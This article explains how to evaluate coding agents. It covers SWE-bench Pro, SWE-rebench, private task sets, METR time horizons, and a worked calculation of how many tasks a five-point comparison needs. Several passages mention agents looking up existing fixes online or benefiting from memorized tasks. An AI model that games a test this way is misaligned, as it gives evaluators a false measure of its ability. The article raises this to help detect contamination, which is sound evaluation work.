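Deng and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro from pairs of consecutive commits where the later commit fixes a bug or adds a feature. They left out small changes. By their count, 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified require changing only one or two lines, while Pro's reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. They also capped each project at about 100 tasks, so no project dominates the score as Django does in Verified.

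SWE-bench Pro's task descriptions are unusually detailed. One task is to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing information in Google Books. The requirements include the new function's name, `stage_from_google_books`, and the ten fields it must handle. They also require logging a warning and skipping the book if Google returns more than one match.

When Deng and colleagues gave the models only the problem statement, without the extra details SWE-bench Pro normally supplies, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They explain that without those details, the tests reject many valid solutions. Engineers seldom get such a complete specification at work, so the details make the grading fairer but the tasks somewhat less realistic.

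The 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects, the 858 that Scale AI holds out come from 12 others, and the remaining 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. The table compares results on the public tasks and the startups' tasks. Its last two rows combine Scale Labs' public leaderboard with its private one, as Morph (2026), a software vendor, reproduced it in September.

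| Model | Public tasks | Startups' tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Every model did worse on the startups' code, and GPT-5.4's drop, at about 4.5 standard errors, is too large to be chance. The Scale Research Team interpreted the drop in the 2025 results as evidence that models were worse at new problems in commercial code. The comparison helps a company decide how far to trust an agent with its own code, but it doesn't show how many points models gain from memory, because the two sets differ in other ways. The startups' code may be harder to understand or have worse documentation. Their fixes also aren't online, so an agent can't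 look them up during the test.

Comparing two models' drops is more informative because both models face the same tasks. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points more than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. That difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 5 points if we treat the four scores as independent. If it is real, GPT-5.4 may depend more on familiar code or look up more answers.

The settings also have to match. The public leaderboard now lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7%, from the later run with looser limits, while the private leaderboard still lists it at 9.1%. Most of the 33.6-point gap comes from the change in limits.

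The 858 held-out tasks would make a better control because their projects and licences are similar to those of the public tasks. A model that did much worse on the held-out tasks would probably have trained on the public ones or something close to them. Equal scores wouldn't rule out contamination, though, because the held-out fixes are also on GitHub. Scale AI doesn't plan to put held-out results on its public leaderboard.

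Scores on the public set have little room to improve, since the best already exceed 80% and OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. The startups' tasks leave more room for improvement, but outsiders can't check them for the same faults.

### Tasks that keep changing

SWE-rebench automates the work that people did by hand for SWE-bench. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories and filtered them to about 153,400 candidates. A language model read each project's setup files, wrote installation instructions and revised them if they failed. The researchers then ran the tests before and after each human fix, which left 21,336 working tasks. They released these mainly for training agents and used 294 tasks from 169 repositories as a benchmark, to which they add new tasks.

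Every model runs five times in the same simple scaffold. The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the issues are older than the model's release. This rule is stricter than one based on training cutoffs, and it works even when a developer doesn't publish a cutoff.

Automatic review is the least reliable step. The researchers trained a model on the labels from OpenAI's 2024 review to predict whether a task has a clear description and fair tests. On unseen examples, it was right about the tests 67% of the time and about the description 79% of the time. But about 80% of the examples had the same label for clarity, so always predicting that label would have been about as accurate. Newer models are probably much better at this, as OpenAI's use of agents to audit SWE-bench Pro suggests, but engineers still need to check their work.

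The choice of projects is also skewed toward those that are easy to install, because the software found working installation instructions for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories.

SWE-bench-Live, from Zhang and colleagues, also collects recent issues automatically. Both benchmarks are useful for testing whether a model can solve bugs it hasn't seen, but not for tracking progress from month to month, because each new batch of tasks can be much easier or harder than the last. An evaluator can reduce this problem by running the same older model on every new batch and reporting how far ahead of it each newer model scores.

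### Newly written tasks

When OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro, it called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Developers who write a task from scratch can write the description and tests together, and there is no existing human fix that a model could have memorized.

SWE Atlas, described earlier, uses newly written tasks to cover skills other than bug fixing. A language model does part of the grading, so an evaluator also has to check the model's grading. APEX-SWE, from the company Mercor, includes tasks such as connecting business applications to cloud services and tracing a production failure through logs. Both benchmarks suit an evaluator who cares about these kinds of work, but a high score on either is only indirect evidence of bug-fixing ability.

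Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete at a command line, such as installing software or fitting a statistical model, and checks the results with tests. It measures how well an agent operates a computer, which includes some programming but seldom requires finding a fault in a large, unfamiliar codebase. The tasks are public, so they can leak into training data like any others. Its versions differ greatly in difficulty, so a score is hard to interpret without the version number.

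Developers also build internal suites from their own code. These can be very realistic because the tasks are jobs their engineers needed to do. But the developers choose the tasks, run the tests and decide what to publish. They may also tune their models to the suite over time, which raises the score even if the tasks never enter the training data.

### Keeping private tasks private

An evaluator who tests a hosted model on a private task has to send the task to the model's provider. The provider receives the description, every file the agent opens and every change it makes. It needn't receive the gold patch or the hidden tests, but if the agent succeeds, the transcript contains a working fix. If the provider keeps the transcript and trains its next model on it, that model will have already seen the task.

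This matters most when comparing a model with its predecessor. If the evaluator tested the predecessor on the same private tasks a year ago, the new model may have trained on transcripts of those tests, which would give it an advantage the predecessor didn't have.

Evaluators usually protect their data by having the provider agree not to train on it and, preferably, not to store it. METR, which keeps many of its tasks private, requires such an agreement. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it tests open models only through hosting companies that offer zero data retention. An evaluator can also run an open model on private machines, so that no provider receives the data.

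Outsiders can't easily verify that a provider has deleted data, so it also makes sense to keep some tasks in reserve, use them for one important decision and then retire them. Publishing the retired tasks would let others check their quality.

Private code may also have been used to train a model before anyone turned it into a benchmark. Many programmers use AI assistants, which send parts of the code to a provider. An evaluator who buys code from a startup should ask which assistants its engineers used and whether the providers could train on the data.

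### Measuring tasks in human working time

A percentage score is hard to interpret once the tasks change. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the time a skilled person needs for a task as a common unit. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, then

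$$
P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .
$$

When $t=h$, the probability is one half. If $\beta = 1$, it rises to 80% for tasks a quarter as long.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't describe how long an agent can keep working. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do an employee's daily work. The people METR hires don't know the codebase in advance, so they take longer than a project's own engineers would. METR's tasks have clear goals, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

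Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. At 80% reliability, benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Those estimates were converted from scores on a general index of AI ability, not taken from METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

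METR has struggled to keep enough long tasks in its suite. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, that was too few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded so often that few tasks could show where it starts to fail. METR also had to guess how long some of the long tasks take people, because no one had completed them under timed conditions. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

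*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks, some of which would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained better at coding than at tasks that need judgement.

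The update also includes open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff rated as clearly useful. Tasks like this resemble research more closely than bug fixing does, but they are slow to grade and the result depends on the judges.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

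The trend over several years is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts. Time horizons work well for studying how fast AI is improving, but poorly for detecting a small difference between two successive models.

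### A worked choice

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is better than its predecessor at fixing bugs without supervision, and needs to detect a true improvement of five percentage points. The evaluator cares about bugs the models haven't seen, so resistance to contamination and sound grading matter most. Comparability over many years matters little because both models can attempt the same tasks now.

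The main set should consist of recent bug fixes from private code, all made after the later of the two models' training cutoffs. If a fix became public between the two cutoffs, only the new model could have trained on it, and the comparison would favour that model.

To build each task, one engineer writes a report of what a user would notice, without naming the function at fault. A second engineer fixes the bug from the report alone. If a correct fix fails the tests, the engineers revise the tests or add the missing requirement to the report. They also write a few plausible but wrong patches and strengthen the tests if any pass.

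The evaluator should add the repaired public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which outsiders can rerun, and the latest SWE-rebench tasks, which are public but new. The evaluator can ignore Terminal-Bench and time horizons for this decision because they measure different things.

### How many tasks a five-point difference requires

The calculation starts from the difference between the two models' results on each task. If that difference has variance $V$ across tasks, the standard error of the overall lead on $N$ tasks is $\sqrt{V/N}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, the lead has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

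$$
N \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.
$$

Suppose the predecessor solves 60% of the tasks and the new model solves 65%, including 90% of those the predecessor solves. Then both solve 54%, only the new model solves 11%, and only the predecessor solves 6%. With one attempt at each task,

$$
V = 0.11 + 0.06 - 0.05^2 = 0.1675, \qquad N \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.1675}{0.05^2} \approx 526 .
$$

An evaluator with only the two overall percentages would need about 1,470 tasks, nearly three times as many, because $V$ would be $0.60\times0.40 + 0.65\times0.35 = 0.4675$.

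Repeated attempts reduce the number further, because some of the variance is luck. Devstral-2's scores on the 500 tasks of Verified had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which implies a variance of about $500 \times 0.011^2 \approx 0.06$ per attempt. If both models in the comparison are similar, luck accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.1675. With $K$ attempts per task,

$$
V = 0.0475 + \frac{0.12}{K}.
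$$

| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Total attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 526 |
| 3 | 275 | 825 |
| 5 | 225 | 1,125 |
| 10 | 187 | 1,870 |

Private tasks cost much more to build than to run, so attempting each of the 225 tasks five times makes sense here. With plentiful public tasks, running each one once would be cheaper.

The table treats every task as independent, but tasks from the same project tend to favour the same model. If each project supplies $m$ tasks and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the evaluator needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many tasks. With five tasks per project and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.4 times as many, or 315. The evaluator should build about 350, from 70 projects, because some will prove faulty once agents attempt them.

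The overlap, luck and correlation are all assumptions. A 50-task pilot would give a rough check on the first two, and the evaluator can add tasks if the models disagree more often than expected.

Existing benchmarks are often too small for this job. Under the same assumptions, and ignoring correlation within projects, one run on Pro's 276 startup tasks could reliably detect differences of about 7 points or more. Five runs on the 57 SWE-rebench tasks from February 2026 could reliably detect differences of about 10 points or more.

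### Contamination checks and a rule for conflicting results

Both models in a comparison should run in the same scaffold, with enough turns and time that few attempts reach a limit. The evaluator should delete each project's history after the task's starting commit, block internet access, and read a sample of transcripts for signs that an agent looked up the existing fix.

Another check is to give each model the bug report without the code and see how often its patch passes. On new tasks in private code, almost no patches should pass. If several do, either the reports reveal too much about the fix or the tasks are in the training data.

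Unsupervised use requires a further check because nobody will catch a bad patch that passes the tests. Experienced engineers should review 100 passing patches from each model without knowing which model wrote them. At acceptance rates near 50%, the difference between the models' rates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so this review can detect only a large decline in quality.

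The evaluator should write down how to handle conflicting results before running anything. A reasonable rule would be:

- If the new model leads on the private set and the 95% interval for its lead is entirely above zero, it is better at fixing bugs. With 315 tasks and five attempts each, that requires a lead of at least 3.5 points.
- If it leads clearly on Pro but not on the private set, the improvement is unproven. The evaluator looks for memorized or leaked fixes among the Pro tasks that only the new model solved.
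- If it leads on the private set but not on Pro, the private result stands, unless a review of the failures finds faulty private tasks. Pro may have too little room left to show the improvement.
- The SWE-rebench result can prompt a closer look but can't overrule the private set, because the monthly batches are too small.
- If the engineers accept clearly fewer of the new model's patches, the evaluator doesn't call it better at unsupervised work, whatever the tests show.

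A safety decision needs a different default, because missing a real improvement is more dangerous than wrongly assuming one. Suppose the new model leads by two points on the private set, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 5.5 points. The evaluator can't show that the model has improved, but can't rule out a five-point gain either. A company choosing which model to buy could reasonably stay with the old one, but a developer deciding on safeguards should assume the new model is five points better until a larger test rules that out.
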